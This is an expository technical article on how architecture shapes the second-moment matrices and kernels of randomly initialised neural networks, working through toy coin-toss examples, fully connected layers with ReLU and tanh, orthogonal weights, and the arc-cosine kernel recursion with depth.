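# How architecture shapes the output geometry of randomly initialised neural networks

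## Random weights, features and the matrices that describe them

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. It does this in a chain of simple steps that contain adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the function does something useful. Before training starts, software sets the weights to random numbers.

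A randomly initialised network already has structure. Some combinations of its outputs are larger on average than others, and its output reacts strongly to some changes in the input and hardly at all to others. This structure comes from the architecture, meaning the way the steps connect, and theorists can derive much of it by hand. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the earliest work on infinitely wide networks, from Neal in 1996 to Poole and colleagues in 2016, dealt only with networks before training.

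### Layers, weights and features

The most basic kind of layer, the fully connected layer, takes in a list of numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and produces a new list. Each entry of the new list comes from one neuron, which computes

$$z_i = b_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\, s_j .$$

Neuron $i$ multiplies each input $j$ by a weight $W_{ij}$, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias $b_i$. It then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the result. The most popular one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If the activation function were a straight line, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

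An input's feature vector at a given layer is the list of numbers that the layer produces for that input. In a trained network, a feature may have a meaning. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) gives the example of a neuron that fires when a picture contains a tail or a whisker. Features in a random network have no such meaning, but the feature vectors still have lengths and angles between them.

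Random initialisation means drawing every weight in a network from a fixed probability distribution before training. The weights are random because, if they all started at zero, every neuron in a layer would perform the same computation and the layer would behave as though it had a single neuron. The weights are usually assumed to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that knowing one weight gives no information about another. Identically distributed means that all weights in a layer follow the same distribution, usually a bell curve centred on zero. Its variance is normally some constant divided by the number of incoming signals, since otherwise the sum in the formula above would grow with the width of the layer. The exact shape of the distribution matters little. For wide layers, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* puts the difference between a Gaussian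 and any other distribution with the same mean and variance at the order of one over the width.

When every weight is an independent draw from the same distribution, the network's structure comes from its architecture. A convolutional layer, the usual layer for images, is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest are repeated at many positions in the image. This pattern of zeros and repeats is the same in every random draw. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values into one, often have no weights. The i.i.d. assumption holds only at initialisation, because training makes all the weights depend on the same data.

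### Why second moments

A network small enough to work out by hand illustrates the quantities to measure. The network $f(x) = Wx$ has two input coordinates, two output coordinates, no biases and no activation function. Each of its four weights is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the weights have mean 0 and variance 1, and the sixteen possible networks are equally likely. The test inputs are $a = (1, 1)$, $b = (2, 1)$ and $c = (1, -1)$.

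The average output of the sixteen networks is zero for every input, because each network has a partner with all signs reversed, whose output is the exact negative. The average is also zero at every layer of a deep linear network with zero-mean weights. It therefore gives no information about the architecture. The next simplest quantity is a second moment, the average product of two outputs, which need not be zero because squares do not cancel.

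Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, make the same argument about gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to the input gives the output's rate of change along each input coordinate. Where this gradient averages to zero over the random weights, its second moment still contains information about how the output varies nearby, but its mean does not.

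The second moments of a vector $u$ form the outer product matrix $uu^\top$, whose $(i,j)$ entry is $u_i u_j$. Three such matrices recur in the literature on random networks, and they differ in what their rows and columns represent.

### The three matrices

The **output second-moment matrix** is the average of $f(x)f(x)^\top$ over random weights and test inputs. It has one row and column per output coordinate, and it measures which combinations of outputs tend to be large. In the coin-toss network the first output is $w_{11}x_1 + w_{12}x_2$. When one squares it and averages over the coins, the cross term disappears and $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is left. The product of the first and second outputs averages to zero, because the two outputs use different coins. Each input thus contributes $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ times the identity matrix $I$: 2 for $a$, 5 for $b$, 2 for $c$. The average over the three inputs is

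$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A matrix proportional to the identity is isotropic, meaning that no direction is stronger than any other. The squared first coordinates of the test inputs sum to 6 and the squared second coordinates sum to 3, but this imbalance does not appear in the output matrix.

The **input-gradient matrix** is the average of the outer product of the gradient with itself. It has one row and column per input coordinate, and it measures which changes to the input move the output most. Movahedi and colleagues define it for networks with a single output, so take only the first output of the toy network. Its gradient is $(w_{11}, w_{12})$. The squares of both entries are always 1 and their product averages to 0, so the matrix is exactly $I$. Movahedi and colleagues obtain the same result for any linear model with i.i.d. zero-mean weights, and they read it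 as a "lack of geometric inductive biases". (An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.)

The **kernel** has one row and column per input. Its entries measure how similar a random network makes two inputs look: take the first output for one input, multiply it by the first output for the other, and average over the weights. In the coin-toss network this gives the ordinary inner product $x_1x'_1 + x_2x'_2$, and for $a$, $b$ and $c$ the kernel is

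$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 5 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Inputs $a$ and $c$ are perpendicular, so their kernel entry is 0. With a thousand test inputs, the kernel would have a thousand rows, while the other two matrices would stay two by two. The kernel's diagonal (2, 5, 2) averages to 3, which is also the number in the output second-moment matrix. The numbers match because both matrices hold averaged products of outputs. The output matrix pairs two coordinates for the same input, while the kernel pairs two inputs for the same coordinate.

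The kernel almost fully describes the outputs of a very wide random network. As the layers grow without limit, the outputs become jointly Gaussian, and Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that their covariance then depends only on the architecture, the activation function and the statistics of the initialisation. The review also covers the neural tangent kernel, a different kernel that compares the gradients of the output with respect to the weights and governs how certain very wide networks change during training.

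### Choosing the inputs

The probing distribution is the distribution of inputs that we average over. For the output matrix above, it was uniform over $a$, $b$ and $c$. Probing with $b$ alone would have given $5I$, which has a different scale but the same shape. The input-gradient matrix of the toy network does not depend on the probing distribution, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere.

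The choice of probe can matter more with nonlinear networks. Movahedi and colleagues draw their probes from a standard Gaussian and note that training or validation samples would also work. In *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026) study diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their default probe is an input of all zeros combined with a randomly chosen noise level. The toy network would return only zeros for an all-zero input, but a diffusion network also takes the noise level as an input, so its output need not be zero. Floros and colleagues report that the choice of probe is not critical in practice, although it does have some effect. When they probed with noisy versions of a single picture, the strongest directions in the matrix took on the shapes in that picture.

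### Why average over weights

Suppose the coins produce the network with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. It maps $a$ to $(2, 0)$, $b$ to $(3, 1)$ and $c$ to $(0, 2)$. Averaged over the three inputs, but for this one network only, the second-moment matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 13/3 & 1 \\ 1 & 5/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In this network, the first output is much stronger than the second and the two tend to share a sign, but neither pattern holds on average over the random weights. The network with the two rows swapped is just as likely, and its second output is the stronger. Reversing the sign of the second row in each of these networks turns the off-diagonal 1 into $-1$. Averaging the four matrices gives $3I$ again.

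Averaging over the possible draws cancels the effects of particular random weights and leaves what all networks of that architecture have in common. Real networks have too many weights to list every possible draw, so researchers estimate the average by sampling. Floros and colleagues used a million randomly initialised networks.

### Directions and their strength

In the coin-toss network nothing survives the averaging except an overall scale. That changes as soon as the architecture contains a fixed part. Let a fixed step follow the random layer, in which each new output is twice the corresponding old output plus its neighbour, a crude kind of blurring. Write $\Phi$ for the matrix of that step, with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. The output second-moment matrix becomes

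$$G = 3\,\Phi\Phi^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 15 & 12 \\ 12 & 15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Floros and colleagues use the general form of this example, a fixed matrix applied after a random one, and also obtain $\Phi\Phi^\top$ up to scale.

The average squared size of the output along a direction $v$, given as a vector of length 1, is $v^\top G v$. It is 15 along the first coordinate, 27 along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, where both outputs move together, and 3 along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, where they move in opposite directions. Multiplying $G$ by $(1, 1)$ gives $(27, 27)$, and multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives $(3, -3)$, so $G$ scales each of these vectors without changing its direction. Vectors with this property are the eigenvectors of $G$, and the scaling factors, 27 and 3, are its eigenvalues.

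Each eigenvalue of a second-moment matrix is the average squared strength along its eigenvector. Strength is greatest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and least along the one with the smallest. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) describes a covariance matrix, a closely related case, as an ellipsoid whose longest axis lies along the top eigenvector. An isotropic matrix corresponds to a sphere.

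The eigenvalues also limit how often outputs are large. By Markov's inequality, which Floros and colleagues apply to their diffusion networks, the chance that the output along $v$ reaches size $\gamma$ is at most $v^\top G v / \gamma^2$. For $\gamma = 6$, the chance is at most 3 in 4 along the strong direction of the blurred network and at most 1 in 12 along the weak one.

If we drop the blurring and instead double the first input coordinate before the random layer, the gradient of the first output becomes $(2w_{11}, w_{12})$, and the input-gradient matrix has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, found the same rule in a linear model of pooling, where a fixed filter before the pooling step multiplies each frequency of the input by some factor $m$, and the corresponding entry of the input-gradient matrix is proportional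 to $m^2$.

| Toy network | Eigenvalues, output second-moment matrix | Eigenvalues, input-gradient matrix | Kernel entry for $a$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random layer only | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Random layer, then fixed blurring | 27 and 3 | 5 and 5 | 0 |
| Fixed doubling of one input, then random layer | 9 and 9 | 4 and 1 | 3 |

Blurring the output leaves the input-gradient matrix isotropic, and stretching the input leaves the output matrix isotropic, so an architecture can be strongly anisotropic in input space and isotropic in output space, or the reverse. Stretching the input also makes $a$ and $c$, which were perpendicular, look fairly alike.

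### The Kronecker product

Many of the matrices for real layers are large but repetitive, and the Kronecker product, written $\otimes$, is the shorthand for the repetition. To form $A \otimes B$, replace each entry of $A$ by that entry times the whole of $B$. The toy network with only its random layer supplies an example. List its outputs for two of the inputs in one row: both outputs for $a$, then both outputs for $b$. The second moments of these four numbers, averaged over the coins, are

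$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \otimes \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 0 & 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The left factor is the kernel for $a$ and $b$, and the identity on the right means that different output coordinates are unrelated. Swapping the factors would list the same numbers coordinate by coordinate instead of input by input. The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the products of each eigenvalue of one factor with each eigenvalue of the other. The kernel here has eigenvalues of about 6.85 and 0.15, and the identity has 1 twice, so the four-by-four matrix has 6.85 twice and 0.15 twice. Repeated eigenvalues of this kind are a common sign that an architecture treats several coordinates alike.

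### One name for two matrices

"Average geometry" has two meanings in the original papers. Movahedi and colleagues use it for the input-gradient matrix, and Floros and colleagues use it for the output second-moment matrix. Both papers write it as $\mathbf{G}_{\mathcal{F}}$, and they share an author, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli. Size doesn't distinguish the matrices either, since both have 3,072 rows for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

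The two matrices share a name because a diffusion network learns to approximate the gradient, with respect to the input, of the logarithm of a probability density. If one treats a random diffusion network's output as such a gradient, as Floros and colleagues do, then its output second-moment matrix is the input-gradient matrix of the density that the network implies. This identification is a heuristic, and it does not apply to classifiers, whose outputs are label scores. The names "output second-moment matrix" and "input-gradient matrix" are therefore safer.

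The question is how much of a network's later behaviour can be predicted from these matrices before training. Part of the answer can be derived mathematically, including which layers leave the matrices isotropic and how depth changes them. The rest requires experiments, and the early evidence is puzzling because classifiers seem to learn best along directions with large eigenvalues, while diffusion models seem to learn best along directions with small ones.

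## Fully connected layers: a matrix with two eigenvalues

The coin-toss network treated its two outputs alike, because nothing came after its random weights. An ordinary fully connected layer also has biases and an activation function, and some activation functions make one direction of the output far stronger than the rest. Floros and colleagues work out the general case in their Proposition 1. For a fully connected layer with i.i.d. weights and biases, the output second-moment matrix is

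$$G = \alpha I + \beta\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones, one per output, so $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is an $n$-by-$n$ matrix of ones. Every diagonal entry of $G$ equals $\alpha + \beta$ and every other entry equals $\beta$. With 256 outputs, $G$ therefore has only two different entries, while a general symmetric matrix of that size can have 32,896.

### The derivation

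A fully connected layer computes $z = \phi(Wh + b)$. The vector $h$ is the layer's input, which is either the raw input to the network or the output of any number of earlier layers. The matrix $W$ has one row $w_i$ per neuron, and the activation function $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately. The weights are i.i.d., as are the biases, and both are independent of $h$ and of each other.

For fixed $h$, the output $z_i = \phi(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$ depends only on neuron $i$'s own weights and bias, so the outputs are independent of one another. All rows follow the same distribution, so every output has the same mean $\mu(h)$ and variance $\sigma^2(h)$.

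The entries of the matrix for this one $h$ follow directly. On the diagonal stands the average of $z_i^2$, which is the variance plus the squared mean, $\sigma^2(h) + \mu(h)^2$. Off the diagonal stands the average of $z_i z_j$. For independent quantities the average of a product is the product of the averages, which gives $\mu(h)^2$. Hence

$$G|_h = \sigma^2(h)\, I + \mu(h)^2\, \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

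Now let $h$ vary, as it does with the choice of probe input and with the random weights of earlier layers. Neither $I$ nor $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ depends on $h$, so the averaging affects only their coefficients:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}_h[\sigma^2(h)], \qquad \beta = \mathbb{E}_h[\mu(h)^2].$$

So $\alpha$ is the average variance of an output given $h$, and $\beta$ is the average of its squared mean given $h$. Because the mean is squared before averaging, shifts shared by all the neurons count towards $\beta$ even if they cancel out across probes. If $\mu(h)$ is $+1$ for half of the probes and $-1$ for the other half, the outputs average to zero but $\beta = 1$.

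### The eigenvalues

Each row of $G$ sums to $\alpha + n\beta$, so the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\alpha + n\beta$. If the entries of a vector $v$ sum to zero, then $\mathbf{1}^\top v = 0$ and $Gv = \alpha v$. There are $n-1$ mutually perpendicular directions like this, so the eigenvalue $\alpha$ occurs $n-1$ times. Any vector is its average times $\mathbf{1}$ plus a remainder that sums to zero, so $G$ has no other eigenvalues.

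Since $\beta$ is an average of squares, it cannot be negative, so the all-ones direction is at least as strong as the others, which are all equally strong. If the 256 outputs are the pixels of a 16-by-16 image, for example, the all-ones direction is a change in overall brightness. A checkerboard and a smooth fade from left to right both sum to zero, so a random fully connected layer produces them with the same average strength.

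### ReLU, tanh and the mean activation

Whether $\beta$ is zero depends on whether the activation function has a nonzero average output. Take ReLU, and let the pre-activation $u = w_i \cdot h + b_i$ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU discards the negative half of the curve, so the average of its squared output is $1/2$. Its mean is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$ and its variance is $\tfrac12(1 - 1/\pi)$, constants that Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, use to set the scale of their weights. This gives

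$$\alpha = \frac12 - \frac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.341, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.159 .$$

With 256 neurons, the top eigenvalue is $0.341 + 256 \times 0.159 \approx 41$, about 120 times each of the other 255. The eigenvalues sum to $256 \times \tfrac12 = 128$, so a single direction accounts for about a third of the layer's average squared output.

Tanh maps its input to between $-1$ and $1$ and is odd, meaning $\tanh(-u) = -\tanh(u)$. If the weights and biases are symmetric about zero, then $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely, so the outputs cancel on average for every $h$, $\beta = 0$, and the matrix is isotropic. The table compares four activation functions for 256 neurons and the same bell-curve pre-activation. The sigmoid maps its input to between 0 and 1.

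| Activation | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Top eigenvalue | Share of total in the all-ones direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4% |
| tanh | 0.394 | 0 | 0.394 | 0.4% |
| ReLU | 0.341 | 0.159 | 41 | 32% |
| Sigmoid | 0.043 | 0.25 | 64 | 85% |

Zero-mean weights make $\beta$ zero for the linear layer, but not always for tanh. Let a single weight equal 2 with probability $1/3$ and $-1$ with probability $2/3$. Its mean is zero, but for $h = 1$ the mean of the tanh output is about $-0.19$, so $\beta \approx 0.035$. This effect shrinks in wide layers, because a sum of many such weights approaches a symmetric bell curve. PyTorch, a widely used library, avoids it altogether by drawing the weights and biases of a fully connected layer from uniform distributions centred on zero.

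Many networks end in a linear layer, so their final outputs are isotropic at initialisation. The strong all-ones direction appears in the hidden layers instead.

Depth, data and the design of the earlier layers can change $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and they can change nothing else in the matrix. A three-layer network for images and a three-hundred-layer network for text have the same eigenvectors at a fully connected layer of the same width. For ReLU even the ratio is fixed. If the pre-activation has standard deviation $s$ instead of 1, then $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both grow by a factor of $s^2$, and the top eigenvalue remains $1 + n/(\pi - 1)$ times the others. The whole upstream network contributes one overall scale. (The input-gradient matrix has no such simplicity, since it depends on every layer between input and output.)

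### Why the all-ones direction matters

The next layer receives this lopsided vector. Brock and colleagues fed random images to an untrained 600-layer network without normalisation and measured the average activation and the variance of each channel (one feature computed across the whole image). The squared averages grew quickly with depth until they exceeded the variances, so different images produced strongly correlated activations. In a version without ReLUs, the averages stayed near zero. The averages grow because the weights in each row of a random matrix have a small nonzero sum, which the positive mean of the ReLU outputs turns into a constant offset.

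Brock and colleagues stopped the growth of the averages by subtracting each row's average from that row. Each row then sums to zero, so it gives zero when multiplied by $\mathbf{1}$, and the layer no longer responds to the all-ones part of its input.

The same direction also affects training. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) studies the curvature of the training loss, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. The network has two layers, with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, and its random weights already fit the target exactly. The linear version has 60 directions with nonzero curvature. ReLU adds three more large eigenvalues, one per output, which Kühn and Rosenow trace to the positive average activation. The second moments of the hidden features appear in the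 curvature because the derivative of an output with respect to a last-layer weight is the hidden activation that the weight multiplies.

A large isolated eigenvalue limits the learning rate, the size of each training step. *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories* (2026) describes how, in networks that store and retrieve patterns, a learning rate suited to the many small eigenvalues makes training unstable in the direction of the large one once the network is big enough.

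### Neurons with different variances

The derivation doesn't involve comparing weights in the same row, so these weights can have different variances or depend on one another, as long as every row follows the same distribution. *Richer priors for infinitely wide multi-layer perceptrons* (Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher, 2019) includes single-layer calculations that allow a separate mean and variance for the weights on each input coordinate. Doubling one input of the coin-toss network, which left the output matrix isotropic, is equivalent to quadrupling the variance of one column of weights. The centred rows of Brock and colleagues also meet this condition.

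Differences between rows break the two-eigenvalue form. Suppose that half of 256 ReLU neurons have pre-activations with standard deviation 1 and the other half have standard deviation 2. Entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix is then multiplied by $s_i s_j$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation for neuron $i$. The eigenvalues 0.34 and 1.36 now occur 127 times each, and the remaining two are about 0.54 and 103. The entries of the top eigenvector still all have the same sign, but those for the neurons with standard deviation 2 are about twice as large.

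### Dependent rows

Orthogonal initialisation makes the rows of $W$ perpendicular to one another, so they cannot be independent. They are still exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2023, *Beyond IID weights*).

Exchangeability is enough to give $G$ the two-number form, because if reordering the neurons changes nothing on average, all diagonal entries must be equal and so must all off-diagonal entries. *Deep Sets* (2017), a paper on networks whose inputs are unordered collections, contains the matching lemma that a matrix commuting with every reordering must be a multiple of $I$ plus a multiple of $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. The activation need not act on each neuron separately. A softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one, treats all coordinates alike, so its output has the same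 kind of matrix, with eigenvalue $1/n$ along the all-ones direction.

The meaning of $\beta$ does change. It is now the average product of two different outputs, which need not be a squared mean and can be negative. In a linear layer with two neurons, let the second row be the exact negative of the first. The rows are exchangeable, and with pre-activation variance 1 the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 2I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top ,$$

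whose eigenvalue along the all-ones direction is 0.

Orthogonal weights change very little. Take a square layer of 256 ReLU neurons without biases, whose weight matrix is a uniformly random rotation, scaled so that the pre-activations have variance 1. The vector $Wh$ has a uniformly random direction and a fixed length. With Gaussian weights the direction is also uniform, but the length varies independently of it. The product of two ReLU outputs grows with the square of the length, so only the average squared length matters, which is the same in both cases. The matrix of expected output products is therefore identical for both kinds of weights, with $\alpha \approx 0.341$ and $\beta \approx 0.159$. The only effect of the dependence between the orthogonal rows is that $\beta$ is about 0.0003 smaller than the squared mean output.

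Other properties also carry over when the layer is wide. Nait Saada and colleagues prove that fully connected networks with orthogonal weights, and some with low-rank or structured sparse weights, approach the same Gaussian outputs as networks with i.i.d. weights, and that different neurons are uncorrelated before the activation. *On the validity of kernel approximations for orthogonally-initialized neural networks* (Martens, 2021) extends the standard approximations of the kernel matrix over pairs of inputs to a single orthogonal layer.

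Exchangeability can survive training. According to *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026), the usual optimisers treat hidden neurons alike, so these neurons stay exchangeable across networks trained from different random starts, but output coordinates do not, because each has its own label.

### Weights with a nonzero mean

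If the coins in the toy network land on $+1$ with probability $3/4$, each weight has mean $1/2$ and variance $3/4$, and for an input $x$ each output has mean $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Averaging over the test inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ gives $\alpha = 9/4$ and $\beta = 13/12$, with eigenvalues 2.25 and about 4.42. The matrix keeps the same form, but even a layer without an activation function now has a preferred direction, because all its neurons have the same mean output for a given input.

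Input-convex networks cannot avoid this, because they forbid negative weights in most layers to guarantee that each output is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the input. Hoedt and Klambauer (2023), in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, choose a negative bias that cancels the mean of the pre-activations. This does not remove $\beta$, because the shared term still varies with $h$ and its average square stays positive. Hoedt and Klambauer show that neurons can be uncorrelated only if the mean weight is zero, and they settle for a correlation of $1/2$. For 256 pre-activations of variance 1, this gives an eigenvalue of 128.5 in the all-ones direction and 0.5 in all the others. Networks initialised this way still learned faster and generalised better than those initialised with earlier schemes.

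### When the layer's input depends on its weights

The derivation holds $h$ fixed and averages over $W$, which is invalid if $W$ was used to compute $h$. The standard example is a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step of a sequence. *On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) notes that reusing $W$ leaves "no fresh new randomness" from step to step, so the usual layer-by-layer argument no longer applies.

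If the hidden state starts at zero and all the weights are i.i.d., relabelling the hidden neurons leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the matrix still has the form $\alpha I + \beta\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. However, the formulas for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are no longer justified. Sharing weights may make no difference in very wide networks. *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (2020) finds that the activities in the final layer have the same distribution whether or not the layers share their weights.

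The form itself can fail in language models. A language model stores a vector for each token (a word or word piece) in its vocabulary, and its last layer scores each token as a possible next token. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that some models, including Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, use the same table of vectors for both purposes, while others, such as DeepSeek-V3-Base and OLMo-2, use two separate tables.

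Suppose such a model consists only of the shared table, with nothing between input and output, and each token's vector has 1,000 independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/1000$. If the input is token $k$, then $h$ is row $k$ of the table, and the score of token $k$ is the dot product of that row with itself, which is close to 1. The score of any other token is the dot product of two independent random vectors. The average squared scores, which are the diagonal entries of the matrix, are 1.002 for token $k$ and 0.001 for every other token. The off-diagonal entries are all zero. With two separate tables, every diagonal entry would be 0.001. Averaging over inputs gives a multiple of the identity only if every token is equally likely as an input. If tokens are drawn from real text, common words have larger diagonal entries than rare ones before any training.

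## Depth: how the similarity between two inputs changes from layer to layer

Adding more layers before a fully connected ReLU layer only rescales that layer's output second-moment matrix. The kernel, which has one row and column per input, changes far more. When two inputs at right angles pass through a wide random ReLU network without biases, the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors rises from 0 to about 0.318 after one layer and is close to 1 after many. A deep enough network of this kind gives nearly the same features, up to scale, for any two inputs.

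### The kernel recursion

Let $z_i(x)$ be the pre-activation of neuron $i$ for input $x$, and let $h_j(x)$ be the pre-activations one layer earlier, so that

$$z_i(x) = b_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}\,\phi(h_j(x)).$$

The weights have mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the biases have mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$. To get the kernel entry for $x$ and $x'$, multiply $z_i(x)$ by $z_i(x')$ and average over this layer's weights. The product of the two sums has $N^2$ terms, each with a factor $W_{ij}W_{ik}$. Where $j \neq k$ the weights are independent and the term averages to zero. The other $N$ terms each contribute $\sigma_w^2/N$ times an average product of activations, which gives

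$$K_{\text{next}}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)], \qquad u = h_j(x),\; v = h_j(x').$$

The numbers $u$ and $v$ are the responses of one neuron to the two inputs. If the previous layer is wide, each is a sum of many small independent contributions, so together they follow a two-dimensional Gaussian. The kernel entries $K(x,x)$, $K(x',x')$ and $K(x,x')$ determine this Gaussian, so the new kernel entry depends only on the old ones, and one can compute the kernel of a network of any depth without drawing any weights. The recursion starts from $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, x \cdot x'/d$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates.

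The cosine similarity of two inputs is $\rho = K(x,x')/\sqrt{K(x,x)K(x',x')}$. For inputs of equal length, each layer maps $\rho$ to $C(\rho)$. In a linear network without biases, $C(\rho) = \rho$, so the similarity is the same at every layer.

### The ReLU map

The average for ReLU has a closed form. Let $x$ and $x'$ have length 1 and meet at an angle $\theta$, and let $w$ be a neuron's Gaussian weight vector with variance 1 per entry. Only the part of $w$ in the plane of the two inputs matters. Its direction is uniformly random, at some angle $t$ from $x$, and its average squared length is 2. The neuron is active for $x$ when $t$ lies within a right angle of $x$, and for $x'$ when $t$ lies within a right angle of $x'$. Both hold when $t$ is between $\theta - \pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, so

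$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(v)] = \frac{2}{2\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \cos t\,\cos(t-\theta)\,dt = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}.$$

At $\theta = 0$ this equals $1/2$, the average squared ReLU output from the previous section. Dividing by it and writing $\theta = \arccos\rho$ gives

$$C(\rho) = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)}{\pi}.$$

Cho and Saul derived this formula in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* as one of a family they named arc-cosine kernels. Applying it repeatedly from $\rho = 0$ gives similarities of 0.318, 0.494, 0.605 and 0.681 after the first four layers. The similarity reaches 0.87 after ten layers, 0.95 after twenty and 0.996 after a hundred.

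The sequence can only go up. In terms of the angle, the formula reads

$$C(\rho) = \rho + \frac{\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta}{\pi},$$

and the added term is zero at $\theta = 0$ and positive for every larger angle. Two inputs that point in exactly opposite directions come out of the first layer orthogonal, and from there they follow the sequence above. The added term is roughly $\theta^3/3\pi$ for small angles, so the climb slows down as the inputs come together. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, prove that after $l$ layers the remaining gap $1-\rho$ approaches $9\pi^2/(2l^2)$.

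### Where the shared similarity comes from

The first number in the sequence, $1/\pi \approx 0.318$, follows from the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the previous section. When two inputs are orthogonal, a neuron's responses $u$ and $v$ are independent, so the average of $\phi(u)\phi(v)$ is the squared mean activation, $\beta$. Dividing it by the average squared activation, $\alpha + \beta$, gives $1/\pi$. The similarity isn't zero because a positive mean activation gives every feature vector a component along the all-ones direction, so the feature vectors of orthogonal inputs aren't orthogonal.

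The same ratio gives orthogonal inputs a similarity of 0.85 after one sigmoid layer and 0 after one tanh layer without biases.

Other pairs of inputs take a little more work. For inputs of equal length, the map of any activation function is a power series in $\rho$ whose coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. For ReLU without biases it begins

$$C(\rho) = 0.318 + 0.5\,\rho + 0.159\,\rho^2 + 0.013\,\rho^4 + \dots$$

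The constant term comes from the mean activation. Tanh is an odd function, so its series has only odd powers and no constant. Since $\rho^3$ is smaller than $\rho$ when $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, a tanh layer without biases moves any two inputs with a similarity in that range closer to a right angle.

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a factor $\omega$ instead of setting them to zero, lies between ReLU and a linear function. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives its kernel, which gives orthogonal inputs a similarity of $(1-\omega)^2/(\pi(1+\omega^2))$ after one layer. This is 0.318 for ReLU ($\omega = 0$), 0.255 for $\omega = 0.1$, 0.064 for $\omega = 0.5$ and 0 for a linear layer ($\omega = 1$).

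Biases have the same effect as a positive mean activation. Every input receives the same bias, which adds $\sigma_b^2$ to every entry of the kernel, so a tanh network with biases can make inputs more alike. In untrained transformers, the representations of unrelated sequences also contract towards one shared direction, an effect that *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes to asymmetric activations.

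The kernel of many inputs ends up looking like the output matrix of a single layer. Suppose 100 inputs of equal length are all orthogonal to one another. After twenty ReLU layers every pair has similarity 0.948, so the kernel, scaled to have ones on its diagonal, is $0.052\,I + 0.948\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. It has one eigenvalue of about 95 and 99 eigenvalues of about 0.05. The large one belongs to functions that give every input the same value. (Kernel eigenvalues also govern how many examples a learner needs, which matters for generalisation.)

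### The Gaussian process limit

The recursion describes averages of products. In a very wide network, these averages determine the whole distribution of the outputs, because the outputs become Gaussian with mean zero and such a distribution has no other parameters. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that the outputs become Gaussian in networks with one hidden layer. Each output is a sum of independent, identically distributed terms, one per hidden neuron, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as the number of neurons grows. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, so in the limit the network is a Gaussian process.

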